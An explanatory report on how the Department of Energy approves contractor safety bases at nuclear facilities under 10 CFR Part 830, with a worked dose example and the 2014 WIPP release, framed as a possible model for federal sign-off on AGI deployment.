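# Federal approval of safety bases at contractor-run nuclear facilities as a model for AGI deployment sign-off

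## How contractor-run nuclear facilities came under federal approval

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns or leases nuclear facilities across the country, including the plants and laboratories that make and maintain US nuclear weapons. Private contractors run most of them. Before a contractor can start up a new facility that holds enough radioactive material to cause serious harm, it must analyze in writing what could go wrong there and set out the controls that will prevent it. DOE calls the analysis and the controls together the safety basis, and a federal official must approve it. The requirement is in Part 830 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 830), which the government publishes online in the eCFR. Under the eCFR's *DOE approval of safety basis*, as in force in June 2026, a contractor "may not begin operation" of a new facility or a major modification until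 DOE has issued a report approving its safety basis.

The arrangement is a possible model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. If the federal government hired private firms to build AGI, it would face the same problem DOE has faced for decades, which is that the people who best understand the hazard work for the contractors, while the public expects the government to answer for it.

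### The parties and the documents

The Department of Energy (DOE) usually hires a management and operating contractor, a company or consortium, to run a whole laboratory or plant on the government's behalf. DOE's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2000), the notice that introduced the safety basis requirements, allows a subcontractor to write the safety analysis but holds the contractor in charge of the facility responsible for it. A DOE field office at or near the site oversees the contractor and usually approves its safety bases. The weapons sites belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of DOE that Congress created in 1999.

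DOE sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how much harm an accident could do and how far away, and a facility's category determines whether it needs an approved safety basis. An accident at a category 1 facility could have significant consequences beyond the site boundary. At a category 2 facility, significant consequences could extend across the site, and at a category 3 facility they would be only local. Facilities in all three categories need an approved safety basis. Those below category 3 don't, but DOE's quality assurance and radiation protection rules still apply to them.

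Five documents or procedures come up repeatedly in the working of the rule. The definitions here follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Safety Management* (2008), except for the last, which comes from DOE's guidance:

- The documented safety analysis is the contractor's written account of the facility, its hazards, the accidents that could happen there and the controls against them.
- Technical safety requirements are the binding limits and administrative rules that the contractor derives from that analysis, for example a limit on a process variable or a schedule for testing a safety system.
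- The safety evaluation report is DOE's own document. It records the federal review and the grounds for approval, along with any conditions that the contractor must then meet.
- An unreviewed safety question is a change or a discovery that falls outside what DOE has approved. The contractor needs federal approval before it takes any action that involves one.
- A justification for continued operations is a temporary case for carrying on while the contractor repairs a flaw in the safety basis, and it too needs DOE's approval.

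The safety documents must provide "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for workers, the public and the environment. That standard leaves room for judgement, so someone has to decide whether the documents meet it.

### Self-regulation and its critics

For most of the history of the weapons complex, nobody outside the program regulated its safety. *Successful Transition of DOE*, a conference paper on the regulation of DOE sites, dates self-regulation from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the wartime bomb program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission both ran the program and judged its safety. When Congress broke up the commission in the 1970s, commercial power reactors went to a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while the weapons complex ended up in DOE, founded in 1977. A utility that wanted to run a reactor now needed a licence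 from an agency with no stake in selling electricity, but the weapons plants still had no outside regulator. Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history, attributes the long survival of this arrangement to the Cold War, when the urgency of the arms race made it acceptable to work in secret and put production ahead of safety.

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 made that position much harder to hold. Energy Secretary John Herrington asked the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering what the accident meant for 11 of DOE's larger reactors, and the academies appointed a committee with experience particularly in commercial and naval reactors. The National Academies' *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* presented the committee's first results, which covered the four reactors that made material for nuclear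 weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), the committee concluded that DOE had failed to assure safety at the four reactors and could not rule out a severe accident. It also found that neither DOE nor its contractors fully understood how the reactors might behave in such an accident, or whether the safety systems would cope. DOE officials conceded many of the shortcomings. The lack of understanding matters for any scheme of federal approval, because approving a safety analysis provides little assurance if neither the government nor the contractor knows enough to write a good one.

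Members of Congress had already begun looking for an outside overseer. Shortly before the committee reported, critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* called DOE essentially self-regulating and accused it of permitting shortcuts that commercial plants could not take. Representative Ron Wyden proposed putting the weapons complex under an independent agency, and both chambers were considering similar bills. Safety problems then added to the pressure. Time's *Environment Bad Scene at Rocky Flats*, published late in the Reagan presidency, reported that DOE had stopped making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, at its Savannah River reactors for safety reasons. Less than two months later, Building 771 at the Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado shut down after an accident exposed three people to radioactive material. Herrington had to assure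 the president that the country could still make nuclear bombs.

In 1988 Congress passed two laws that shaped later oversight. One created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent body of five technical experts. Offenhauer recounts that few in Congress or the administration disputed the need for such a body, but there was a long argument about its powers. Some policymakers feared that a full regulator would bring about "unilateral disarmament" through delay and expense. As a compromise, Congress made the board an adviser. It can investigate, issue subpoenas, hold public hearings and send formal recommendations to the secretary of energy, who must answer them but need not accept them. It cannot approve a facility or stop one from operating. Offenhauer reports that successive secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first two decades and drew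 up plans to carry them out. That is a good record for a body without enforcement powers, but the board commissioned the history, and a plan to fix a hazard does not show that the hazard was fixed.

The other law was the Price-Anderson Amendments Act, which revised the federal statute on liability for nuclear accidents. It allowed DOE to penalize contractors that broke its nuclear safety requirements. To use that power fully, DOE needed to issue those requirements as regulations, but at the time most of them were internal orders that it wrote into contracts.

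### From contract terms to regulation, 1991–2001

The Department of Energy (DOE) took almost a decade to turn the orders into regulations, a process it described in its notice of 2000. In December 1991 it proposed two new parts of its regulations. Part 820, completed in August 1993, set the procedure for investigating and punishing violations. Part 830 was to contain the safety duties, under nine headings: quality assurance, safety analysis reports, technical safety requirements, unreviewed safety questions, conduct of operations, maintenance, training and certification, the reporting of defects, and the reporting of incidents. By April 1994 DOE had finished only the general provisions and the section on quality assurance, which covers the management systems that keep work and equipment up to specification.

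While the remaining eight waited, it was unclear whether DOE would go on judging the safety of its own facilities. A 1994 bill would have put new DOE facilities under external regulation immediately. It failed, but DOE responded by setting up a 25-member advisory committee on the question. In announcing one of the committee's meetings, the Department of Energy (1995) said that it regulated many aspects of nuclear safety itself. The committee's final report that December referred to evidence that "self-regulation has failed", which the General Accounting Office (GAO) quoted to Congress in 1998. A DOE task force then listed the benefits of external regulation, including an end to the "inherent conflict of interest" in regulating oneself. DOE announced that it would phase out self-regulation over ten years, beginning with legislation by 1998. By May of that year, according to GAO's *Department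 of Energy* (1998), the department's position had become unclear.

DOE kept the power to approve its own facilities, and the pressure shifted to making its rules enforceable. In June 1999 GAO urged it to finish the outstanding regulations quickly and to stop exempting nonprofit educational institutions from fines. The exemption mattered because universities ran some of the weapons laboratories. DOE did not address the exemption in the rulemaking, but it published the safety basis requirements as an interim final rule on October 10, 2000.

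The interim rule was shorter than the 1991 proposal. Safety analysis, technical safety requirements and unreviewed safety questions became the new safety basis requirements. DOE dropped the separate rules for conduct of operations, maintenance and training because it expected each contractor's safety analysis to establish what the facility needed in those areas. The two reporting duties stayed in contracts. Most commenters on the proposal wanted DOE to set objectives and let contractors decide how to meet them, and DOE largely agreed. A contractor may propose its own method of analysis, subject to federal approval. Commenters split almost evenly on whether category 3 facilities belonged under Part 830, and DOE kept them in but offered a simpler method for analysing them.

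DOE acknowledged that little of the rule's substance was new. Its orders already set out safety basis duties, and contractors were bound to them by contract. DOE issued the rule because it considered these duties so fundamental that it wanted them to be clearly enforceable under the Price-Anderson amendments. A contractor that ignored its safety basis would now risk civil penalties as well as a contract dispute.

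The rule also covered more weapons work than its predecessor, because in 2000 DOE removed an earlier exclusion for its nuclear explosives safety program. Part 830 still excludes the Navy's reactor program, facilities that the NRC licenses, and the launch of nuclear power systems into space. DOE noted that the Office of the President approves the safety analyses for those launches, well above the level of a field office.

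The Department of Energy (DOE) adopted the interim rule with minor changes on January 10, 2001, after more than 30 parties, most of them DOE contractors, had commented on it (*Nuclear Safety Management*, 2001). The printed notice gave February 9 as the effective date, but DOE postponed it. Black, the DOE official in charge of the rule, gives the date as April 10 in the presentation *10 CFR Part 830 Nuclear Safety Management Rule*. Facilities already in operation had until April 2003 to submit a safety basis that met the new requirements, and they kept operating under the old one in the meantime. When it amended the rule, the Department of Energy (2020) attributed the rule's origin to the academies' reviews, the Price-Anderson amendments and the department's own efforts to improve safety.

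### Who analyses and who authorizes

Federal policy defines an inherently governmental function as a task so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees may perform it. An agency can pay a firm to study a question, draft a document or run a plant, but its own staff must make the decisions that commit the government on the public's behalf.

Part 830 divides the work in much the same way. The contractor defines the work, identifies and analyses the hazards, categorises the facility, writes the documented safety analysis and chooses the controls. DOE decides whether the result is good enough. It can also impose its own conditions or controls, which the contractor must write into the safety basis. According to the policy statement attached to the regulation, DOE conducts this review because it has "ultimate responsibility for the safety of its facilities".

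Approval also changes what the contractor is accountable for. The Code of Federal Regulations explains that once DOE has approved a safety basis, it will not bring enforcement action over the documents unless the information behind them was materially incomplete or inaccurate. Enforcement focuses on whether the contractor works within the approved limits. If an honest analysis misses a hazard and the official approves it, the government bears much of the responsibility. The official therefore needs enough expertise to read the contractor's analysis and find what it missed.

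The approving official also works for DOE, which owns the facility. DOE needs the plutonium parts and research that its sites produce, and it also approves the safety of the work that produces them. Critics in the 1990s asked for an outside regulator because of this conflict, but the 2001 rule left the conflict in place. Under Part 830, the government rather than the contractor gives the approval, but the people who decide whether the work is safe are separate from the people who want it done only to the extent that DOE arranges this internally.

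In a contractor-run AGI program, the government would own or direct the effort and private firms would build the system. A firm would need federal sign-off before going on to a specified stage of training or deployment. As at a DOE plant, the firm would write the safety analysis and a federal official would decide whether to approve it. Whether this would be wise depends on how well federal approval has worked at nuclear facilities over the past quarter century, and on whether it would work for a technology whose hazards may be much harder to analyse than those of a plutonium plant.

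## What an official approves: the rule, the documents and the dose calculation

The approval that Part 830 requires before a nuclear facility starts up is the last of several. Suppose that the contractor at a weapons site plans a new building where workers will melt and cast plutonium. The contractor must follow sections 830.201 to 830.207 of the regulation, which the Department of Energy (DOE) amended in 2020, and the more detailed DOE orders and standards that its contract makes binding.

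### From the first inventory to the start of work

The contractor first adds up the radioactive material the building will hold, because this inventory determines the hazard category. For this step, the rule cites the 1997 revision of a 1992 DOE standard, although DOE has a newer edition, which DNFSB (2026) dates to January 2019. The imagined building would hold enough plutonium to fall in category 2.

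DOE must then approve the safety criteria for the design before construction, unless the contractor adopts the criteria DOE has already published. It must also approve a preliminary documented safety analysis, which gives reasons to expect that the finished building can run safely. Until then, the contractor may not buy materials or components or start building. DOE can permit limited early work if it decides that the work would not harm public health and safety and would serve the department's interests.

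The policy statement attached to the rule says the early review is meant to avoid spending money on a plant that DOE will later find unacceptable. The arrangement also puts pressure on the final decision about whether the building may operate, because by then DOE has approved the design and paid for the construction, and a refusal would be expensive.

The contractor writes the full documented safety analysis for the building as it stands. Section 830.204 requires the contractor to describe the facility and the work, systematically identify natural and man-made hazards, and evaluate normal, abnormal and accident conditions. The contractor then derives the controls from that evaluation and shows that they are adequate. It also describes the programs that safe operation depends on, such as training, maintenance and fire protection. Because this building handles plutonium, the contractor must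 explain how it will prevent an accidental chain reaction.

The technical safety requirements turn the analysis into limits that operators can follow. In the imagined building, they might cap the plutonium on the casting line, require the ventilation fans to run during work and set a schedule for testing the sprinklers. DOE must approve the requirements before the contractor uses them and must approve every later change. The strictest are safety limits, which protect the physical barriers against a release. According to the rule's policy statement, as FindLaw reproduces it, a contractor that violates a safety limit should need DOE's authorization to restart. In an emergency, operators may depart from a requirement if the danger is imminent and a designated person approves, but the contractor must report the departure to DOE as soon as practicable.

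After submitting the documents, the contractor may not start up the facility until "the issuance of a safety evaluation report in which DOE approves the safety basis" (section 830.207(a) in the eCFR). The rule sets no deadline for the report, and silence does not count as approval. By contrast, a contractor's quality assurance program counts as approved after 90 days unless DOE acts sooner. A slow review of a new building's safety basis therefore delays the work but does not allow the building to start up without approval.

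An existing facility, by contrast, keeps operating during a delay. While DOE considers an amended safety basis, section 830.207(b) requires the contractor to keep working under the one DOE approved earlier, so any improvement in the new version that needs DOE's approval has to wait.

The new building cannot start operating on an approved safety basis alone. DOE has a separate order on readiness, and the latest edition on the DNFSB's February 2026 list dates from September 2024. The contractor checks its own readiness, then a federal team checks it separately before an official authorizes the start. The safety analysis may assume trained operators and working fans, and these reviews establish whether the building has them.

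### How officials review the documents

Within DOE, a senior official, such as the assistant secretary whose program runs the facility, is primarily responsible for ensuring that DOE reviews the safety basis properly and on time. In practice, someone closer to the site usually signs the approval. DOE's *Review and Approval of Nuclear Facility Safety Basis and Safety Design Basis* (2016), known as DOE-STD-1104, describes how the head of a program office designates a "safety basis approval authority", who has the power to approve the documents and is DOE's single point of contact with the contractor during the review.

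The approval authority should set up a review team and choose its leader. The leader must have had no responsibility for preparing the documents and must be technically competent in safety analysis and the facility's operations. The leader manages the review and recommends whether to approve. DOE says a separate team is needed because the same official is typically responsible for both the preparation and the approval of the documents. The reviewers are independent of the people who wrote the analysis, but they still report to the official responsible for both.

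The team compares the analysis with the facility and the proposed work, and considers whether the contractor has identified the hazards, analysed the accidents properly, provided several layers of protection and derived the operating limits from the analysis. In a comparison of two earlier editions of the review standard, DOE (2015) gives an example of an unacceptable submission for a spent fuel store. The store's mission includes cutting fuel elements into smaller pieces, but the analysis leaves out the cutting. A careful generalist could catch that omission by comparing the analysis with the store's mission. A specialist would have to judge whether the contractor has chosen a severe enough fire or overestimated how well a filter would work.

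For such questions, the review standard provides general guidance and leaves most technical detail to other documents. DOE states that the standard is not a Standard Review Plan like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, which gives reviewers detailed criteria for each subject. DOE attributes the difference partly to the diversity of its facilities. A plutonium foundry, a waste store and a tritium plant have little equipment in common, so one checklist for all of them would be hard to write. The review therefore depends heavily on the reviewers' expertise.

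After the review, the official can approve the submission, reject it or approve it with conditions. In the imagined building, a condition might limit the casting line to half the planned amount of plutonium until tests show that the fire doors close properly. Such conditions become part of the safety basis, so the contractor must follow them just as it must follow the controls it proposed.

Conditions let DOE approve useful work before the contractor has resolved every problem. But an official under pressure to open a plant may approve it with a list of promised repairs when refusing would be safer. A promise to finish an analysis later does not reduce the hazard in the meantime, unlike a condition that restricts work from the first day.

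### How the contractor calculates a dose

DOE-STD-3009 is the usual method for preparing the safety analysis at most of DOE's nonreactor facilities. The current edition is DOE's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014). According to DOE's answers to common questions (DOE, 2026), it revised the 1994 edition to apply 20 years of experience and to meet a commitment it had made in response to a DNFSB recommendation. According to an earlier version of those answers (DOE, 2026), the revision clarified how to use the dose guideline and how to choose "bounding" values, which are pessimistic enough to cover the conditions that could really occur.

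The contractor first lists what could cause harm. A table of requirements from DOE (2015) includes radioactive and toxic materials, flammable and explosive substances, and sources of mechanical, chemical or electrical energy. For each hazard, the contractor records the form, type, location and total quantity, then works out how the hazards could combine in an accident. In the plutonium foundry, an electrical fault might ignite solvent beside the casting line and start a fire that heats the plutonium.

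To estimate how much material a person outside could inhale, the contractor multiplies five quantities:

Release = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

- The material at risk is the amount of radioactive material that the accident could reach.
- The damage ratio is the fraction of that material that the accident actually affects.
- The airborne release fraction is the share of the affected material that becomes suspended in the air.
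- The respirable fraction is the share of the airborne material in particles small enough to reach the lungs.
- The leak path factor is the share of those particles that gets out of the building.

The first quantity is an amount and the other four are fractions between 0 and 1. A DOE handbook of experimental data, first issued in 1994, gives values for the airborne release and respirable fractions. The damage ratio and the leak path factor depend much more on the building and the accident. The contractor has to decide, for example, how far a fire would spread, or how much smoke would escape through doors that people open as they leave.

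A second multiplication converts the release into a dose:

Dose = release × dispersion factor × breathing rate × dose coefficient

The dispersion factor describes how much the plume thins before it reaches the site boundary, given the distance and assuming unfavorable weather. The breathing rate determines how much contaminated air a person there would inhale. The dose coefficient converts the inhaled material into rem, a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the biological effect of different kinds of radiation. For plutonium, which stays in the body for decades, the result includes the dose the person would receive over the next 50 years.

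The contractor first calculates the unmitigated dose, which assumes that no safety controls work, and compares it with DOE's evaluation guideline of 25 rem. For scale, DOE normally limits its radiation workers to 5 rem a year. If the unmitigated dose exceeds 25 rem, the contractor must protect the public with safety class controls, DOE's highest grade. If it is between 5 and 25 rem, the contractor should consider such controls and justify its choice. The contractor then calculates the mitigated dose, which assumes that the controls work.

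The 25 rem figure is a guideline for choosing controls and does not mean that DOE regards such a dose to the public as acceptable. It does not govern protection inside the building, where contractors rely more on qualitative judgement about the danger to workers. Once the contractor accepts an accident as plausible, it compares the full dose with the guideline, however unlikely the accident is.

### One assumption in an invented example

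The following numbers for the plutonium foundry are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A fire could reach 20,000 grams of plutonium. The damage ratio is 0.5, so the fire affects 10,000 grams. With an airborne release fraction of 0.02, it puts 200 grams into the air, and with a respirable fraction of 0.6, 120 grams of that could reach a person's lungs. For the unmitigated case, the contractor assumes that all 120 grams leave the building (a leak path factor of 1). If each gram that escapes gives a person at the site boundary a dose of 0.5 rem, the unmitigated dose is 60 rem.

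| Leak path factor | Respirable plutonium that escapes | Dose at the site boundary | Compared with 25 rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmitigated) | 120 grams | 60 rem | Above |
| 0.5 | 60 grams | 30 rem | Above |
| 0.1 | 12 grams | 6 rem | Below |

Because the calculated dose is 60 rem, the building needs safety class controls. If the official accepts a leak path factor of 0.1, the walls and doors may be enough, because they reduce the dose to 6 rem. The contractor would then have to maintain them to the standard that the analysis assumes. If the right value is 0.5, the dose is still 30 rem, and the contractor would have to add another control, such as filtered ventilation that can keep running through a fire, or keep less plutonium in the building.

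The difference can cost a great deal of money. DOE's facility safety order normally requires active safety class systems, such as powered fans, to keep working after any single component fails. That can require duplicate fans, separate power supplies and better instruments, which the contractor must install and test. A contractor therefore has a financial reason to argue for 0.1, and the argument may depend on an assumption such as how long a door stays open during an evacuation. DOE and the DNFSB have disputed assumptions of this kind at the Los Alamos plutonium facility.

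Changing the damage ratio can have an even larger effect. If the contractor persuades DOE that the fire would affect only a fifth of the plutonium, the damage ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the unmitigated dose from 60 to 24 rem. That is just under the guideline, so the contractor no longer has to provide safety class controls, though it still has to consider them.

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If each of the five quantities in the release formula were half its true value, the estimated release would be one thirty-second of the real one. Bounding values overestimate the release instead, which protects the public but can also require equipment that the building does not need. Reviewers therefore have to check the source of each number as well as the final dose.

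The contractor can turn some assumptions into rules. For example, it can adopt 20,000 grams as an inventory limit, enforced through the technical safety requirements, so that the fire never reaches more than that. It is harder to control by rule how smoke moves through a damaged building, so DOE has to rely more on tests, models and expert judgement. Someone approving an AI system would likewise have to separate assumptions that operating limits can enforce from claims about behavior that have to be tested. They would also need some equivalent of the 25 rem guideline, or have to decide without one.

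### The standards after the August 2026 revisions

In August 2026 DOE replaced many of the directives that support the regulation. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the first phase revised or cancelled about 58 directives, including 34 in the laboratory's contract. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) reported that DOE had earlier called the effort Project Velocity. DOE's announcement, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), presented the changes as a way to free scientists from outdated and duplicative requirements while keeping rigorous safety standards.

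Both standards described above remain in use. DOE's *Facility Safety* (2026), an order approved on August 5, replaces an order from 2012. It requires officials to review safety bases using the 2016 edition of DOE-STD-1104, and it requires contractors to use the 2014 edition of DOE-STD-3009 for specified new nonreactor facilities.

The order does loosen their status. The DNFSB's February list labels both standards "invoked", DOE's term for a technical standard that an order makes mandatory. The August order leaves its heading for invoked standards empty and lists both as "referenced standards". It still describes them as required, but the approval authority may accept alternatives. The contractor's part of the order still explains how to obtain relief from invoked standards. The drafting makes it hard to tell how much the new label changes, and that may depend on how readily officials accept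 alternatives.

The approval authority also decides most requests for exemptions from the order, and must do so within 14 calendar days of receiving a substantially complete request. For industry codes, such as those for pumps and cranes, the contractor approves its own exemptions. An alternative to an industry code must provide at least the same level of safety, but the contractor also judges whether it does. Under these provisions, safety depends more on the technical ability of one federal official and on the contractor's engineers.

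Existing facilities might not move to the new terms immediately, because requirements from a cancelled order that are included in a contract stay in force until DOE modifies the contract. Some older facilities also have safety analyses based on the 1994 edition of DOE-STD-3009. In June 2015, DOE required existing defense facilities to be evaluated against the 2014 edition if they had used DOE-STD-3009, could produce an unmitigated offsite dose above 5 rem, and were expected to operate for more than three years (DOE, 2015). An evaluation that finds weaknesses in an old analysis does not necessarily oblige the contractor to write a new one.

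The August order does not amend Part 830. A contractor that receives relief from the order still needs an approved safety basis, unless it obtains an exemption from Part 830 through a separate DOE procedure.

### Changes and discoveries after approval

An approved safety basis describes a facility at one point in time. Afterward, equipment wears out, contractors change their methods, and engineers find mistakes. DOE could not approve every replacement bolt without stopping work, but its approval would soon mean very little if contractors could change anything they liked. DOE therefore uses the unreviewed safety question process to decide which changes need federal attention.

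The contractor applies the test first, using a procedure that DOE has approved. It must do so before making a temporary or permanent change to the facility or procedures described in the safety analysis, before running any test or experiment that the analysis does not describe, and when it learns that the analysis may be inadequate. Contractors can adapt many other parts of Part 830 to the size of the hazard, but not this process.

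A change or discovery is an unreviewed safety question if any one of three conditions holds:

- It could increase the probability or consequences of an accident, or of a failure of important safety equipment, that the analysis has already evaluated.
- It could create the possibility of an accident or equipment failure of a different type from any in the analysis.
- The analysis may not be bounding or may be inadequate in some other way.

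Suppose the contractor at the plutonium foundry wants to install a hotter furnace. If the new furnace could make a fire more likely, the contractor must get DOE's approval first. If the contractor concludes that none of the conditions applies, it can go ahead. DOE receives a summary of these decisions once a year, so unless someone at the field office notices a mistake earlier, federal officials may not learn of it until the furnace has been running for months. Changes to the technical safety requirements always need DOE's approval.

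The contractor must take further steps when it discovers a possible flaw in the analysis. For example, an inspection at the foundry might find that the fire doors do not close fully, although the leak path factor of 0.1 depends on closed doors. The contractor must put the building in a safe condition, which could mean stopping the casting line, and notify DOE. It must then determine whether the discovery is an unreviewed safety question and report the result promptly. Before lifting any safety restrictions it imposed, it must give DOE a written evaluation of the situation.

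If the flaw is an unreviewed safety question and the contractor wants to resume work before repairing the doors and correcting the analysis, it can submit a justification for continued operations, which asks DOE to approve a temporary change to the safety basis. For the foundry, this might mean running the line with less plutonium and a fire watch beside the doors. Part 830 does not mention these justifications by name, but DOE can approve them under its authority over unreviewed safety questions.

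This procedure keeps the government involved after the first approval, but it relies heavily on the contractor's honesty and skill. The contractor decides whether a discovery calls the analysis into question and whether a proposed change needs DOE's approval. If a developer modified an AI system every few weeks, these decisions could matter more than the original sign-off, because an official would see most of the changes only if the developer classed them as significant.

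### What the 2020 amendment changed

Until November 18, 2020, the Department of Energy (DOE) had to approve the contractor's annual update of the safety analysis. A final rule, which DOE had proposed in August 2018, ended that requirement. Each year the contractor now sends DOE either the current analysis or a letter stating that nothing has changed. DOE can still review a safety basis at any time and order changes, and it must still approve any change that involves an unreviewed safety question.

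DOE argued that annual approval repeated decisions it had already made. It preferred to focus on each significant change when the contractor proposed it, and to examine whole safety analyses according to risk. Some commenters feared that this approach would weaken DOE's control, and pointed out that more would depend on the unreviewed safety question process and on DOE's ability to judge the cumulative effect of many changes. DOE agreed that the process would become more important and said it intended this.

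Both positions have merit. An annual signature on a large document can become a formality, and an official who reviews a change before it happens has a better chance of preventing harm. But the annual approval also required a federal official to take responsibility for the whole analysis, including the combined effect of changes the contractor had judged too minor to submit. After the amendment, DOE could still examine the whole analysis but no longer had to reach a decision on it every year.

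The amendment also narrowed the definition of an unreviewed safety question, so that a change no longer qualified because it reduced a "margin of safety". DOE considered the phrase vague and said the test had never shown a safety benefit, because it did not identify problems that the other criteria missed. Commenters noted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had added new criteria when it made a similar change. DOE answered that the commission used those criteria for large reactors but not for other nuclear facilities, and promised to consider more guidance on cumulative changes.

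DOE had proposed letting contractors use any "successor document" to the 1992 standard when assigning hazard categories. Commenters objected that DOE could then change the categories, and therefore which facilities needed an approved safety basis, without public comment. DOE dropped the phrase and committed to making any substantive change by rulemaking, so the regulation still names the 1992 standard.

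DOE has not yet updated all the supporting documents. It said it would revise DOE-STD-1104 to match the new treatment of annual updates, and a later project statement identified the section it would have to remove or modify. But the DNFSB's February 2026 list still dates the standard December 2016, and the August 2026 order directs officials to the 2016 edition.

### Penalties, and what the rule leaves unknown

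A contractor that violates Part 830 can face civil and criminal penalties under 10 CFR Part 820. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments handles nuclear safety enforcement and is separate from the field offices that usually approve safety bases. DOE can penalize a contractor for exceeding an approved plutonium limit or for failing to test a required safety system.

The contractor must analyse chemical and other nonradiological hazards as well as radiation, but the Atomic Energy Act allows DOE to impose these civil penalties only for violations related to nuclear safety. A safety analysis can therefore contain controls that matter to workers but that DOE cannot enforce through these penalties.

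Under the regulation, the federal official can refuse a new facility, impose conditions on it, order changes to its safety basis and review it again at any time. A contract for an AGI program could copy most of these powers. But the regulation does not show how often officials refuse, how long they let conditions remain open, how many changes contractors wrongly decide not to submit, or whether reviewers have enough time and expertise to challenge a leak path factor of 0.1. Evidence on those points has to come from the facilities, particularly those that had an accident despite having an approved safety basis.

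## Accident investigations: the 2014 release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) had a federally approved safety basis when a drum of radioactive waste burst there on February 14, 2014. WIPP, a category 2 facility, is a mine in a thick salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where DOE buries weapons-program waste containing plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. The contractor Nuclear Waste Partnership ran the plant, and DOE's Carlsbad Field Office oversaw the contractor and approved its safety documents.

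A Department of Energy (DOE) official appointed an Accident Investigation Board, which worked in two phases because nobody could enter the mine at first. The board's first report, *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (DOE, 2014), covers how the material escaped from the mine and how the safety basis had changed since 2005. Because investigators start from an accident, they can trace how officials came to approve a weak analysis but cannot tell how many accidents other approvals prevented.

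### The release

Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum the previous December with a mixture of nitrate salts and organic material. Nitrates supply oxygen and organic material acts as fuel, so the mixture can heat itself until the reaction runs out of control. A separate team of technical experts concluded that the reaction began inside the drum and had no external cause, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *WIPP Technical Assessment Team Issues Final Report*. Heat and gas built up until the pressure overcame the drum's vent and seal. The team could not establish the cause with absolute certainty, according to *DOE releases Investigation of Incident at WIPP by Technical Assessment Team*, a summary of its work by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

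Nobody was underground that night. A truck hauling salt had caught fire in the mine nine days earlier, and work with waste had not resumed. One air monitor was sampling the exhaust from the disposal area. Its alarm went off at 11:13 p.m., and about a minute later the reading was more than six times the level that triggers filtration.

In normal operation, the fans discharged unfiltered air from the mine. The alarm automatically redirected the air through two stages of high-efficiency filters on the surface. An operator who happened to be nearby, checking reports of arcing at an electrical substation, opened a fan damper by hand to get the air flowing. But only two dampers closed off the duct that bypassed the filters, and by design they could leak up to 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute.

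By the board's estimates, those dampers greatly increased the release to the environment. Each filter stage had tested at 99.95 percent efficiency, so the two together should have let through about one part in 4 million. From samples taken before and after the filters, the board estimated that the system had captured about 99.5 percent of the airborne material, so one part in 200 escaped. That is about 20,000 times what the filters alone should have let through. An analyst who had taken the leak path factor from the filter tests would have underestimated it by the same factor. The board, which called its figures rough, put the release underground at about 0.1 curie and the release to the environment at 0.0005 curie, both in plutonium-239 equivalent.

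The staff were slow to recognize what had happened. Nobody checked the night workers for contamination before they went home between 6 and 7 a.m. Samples from beyond the filters came back positive at 9:15, and the order to shelter indoors followed at 9:34, more than ten hours after the alarm. The site then tested about 150 people, of whom 21 had initially tested positive for low levels of internal contamination by March 28. A monitoring center affiliated with New Mexico State University found traces of americium and plutonium at an air sampler about 0.6 miles from the site. According to the board, the release was below the federal guidelines for the public and the limits for workers at the site.

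From February 6 to February 10, after the truck fire, the contractor ventilated the mine without filters and without a working monitor in the disposal area. The board concluded that a release in those four days would have had more serious effects, both on workers and off site, than the actual release. Neither DOE nor the contractor's nuclear safety group had reviewed the order that allowed the contractor to operate this way. Neither was required to, because the approved safety basis put the monitors and the ventilation in the lowest safety classification.

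### Errors in the analysis

The board compared successive safety analyses from 2005 onward with the federal reports that approved them. The contractor wrote the 2005 analysis after a DOE headquarters assessment found weaknesses, and it was a substantial improvement on its predecessor. It classed the underground ventilation as "safety significant", the grade below safety class, because the ventilation moved air away from workers placing waste, but it did not credit the filters or the bypass dampers. The contractor relied on weekly inspections of the mine's roof and walls to prevent any collapse large enough to cause a major release.

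In September 2008, the contractor merged two safety analyses, one for waste that workers can handle directly and one for more radioactive waste that they must handle remotely. In the new document, the contractor downgraded the whole underground ventilation system to "balance of plant", DOE's term for equipment that the safety analysis does not rely on. In the same document, it estimated that a roof fall onto waste would have high consequences for workers 100 meters from the release and moderate consequences for the public.

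Because the filters and dampers were not classified as safety equipment, the dampers did not have to meet the nuclear industry's code for air cleaning, and changes to the system received less scrutiny. When the site added larger fans to support more mining, it had a chance to eliminate the bypass dampers but kept them. Eliminating them would have prevented the unfiltered release.

Later revisions weakened the protection against the roof fall itself. The table tracks that accident in an active panel, a group of disposal rooms where workers are still placing waste.

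| Revision of the safety analysis | DOE approval | Treatment of a roof fall in an active panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2008 and 2009 | Rated "anticipated"; a technical safety requirement made weekly inspections binding |
| 2 | January 2011 | Same rating and control, under a new event number |
| 3 | May 2011 | Rated "unlikely"; the inspections became an assumption and the binding requirement disappeared |
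| 4 | August 2013 | Omitted; the analysis covered only a fall in a closed panel, with low consequences for everyone |

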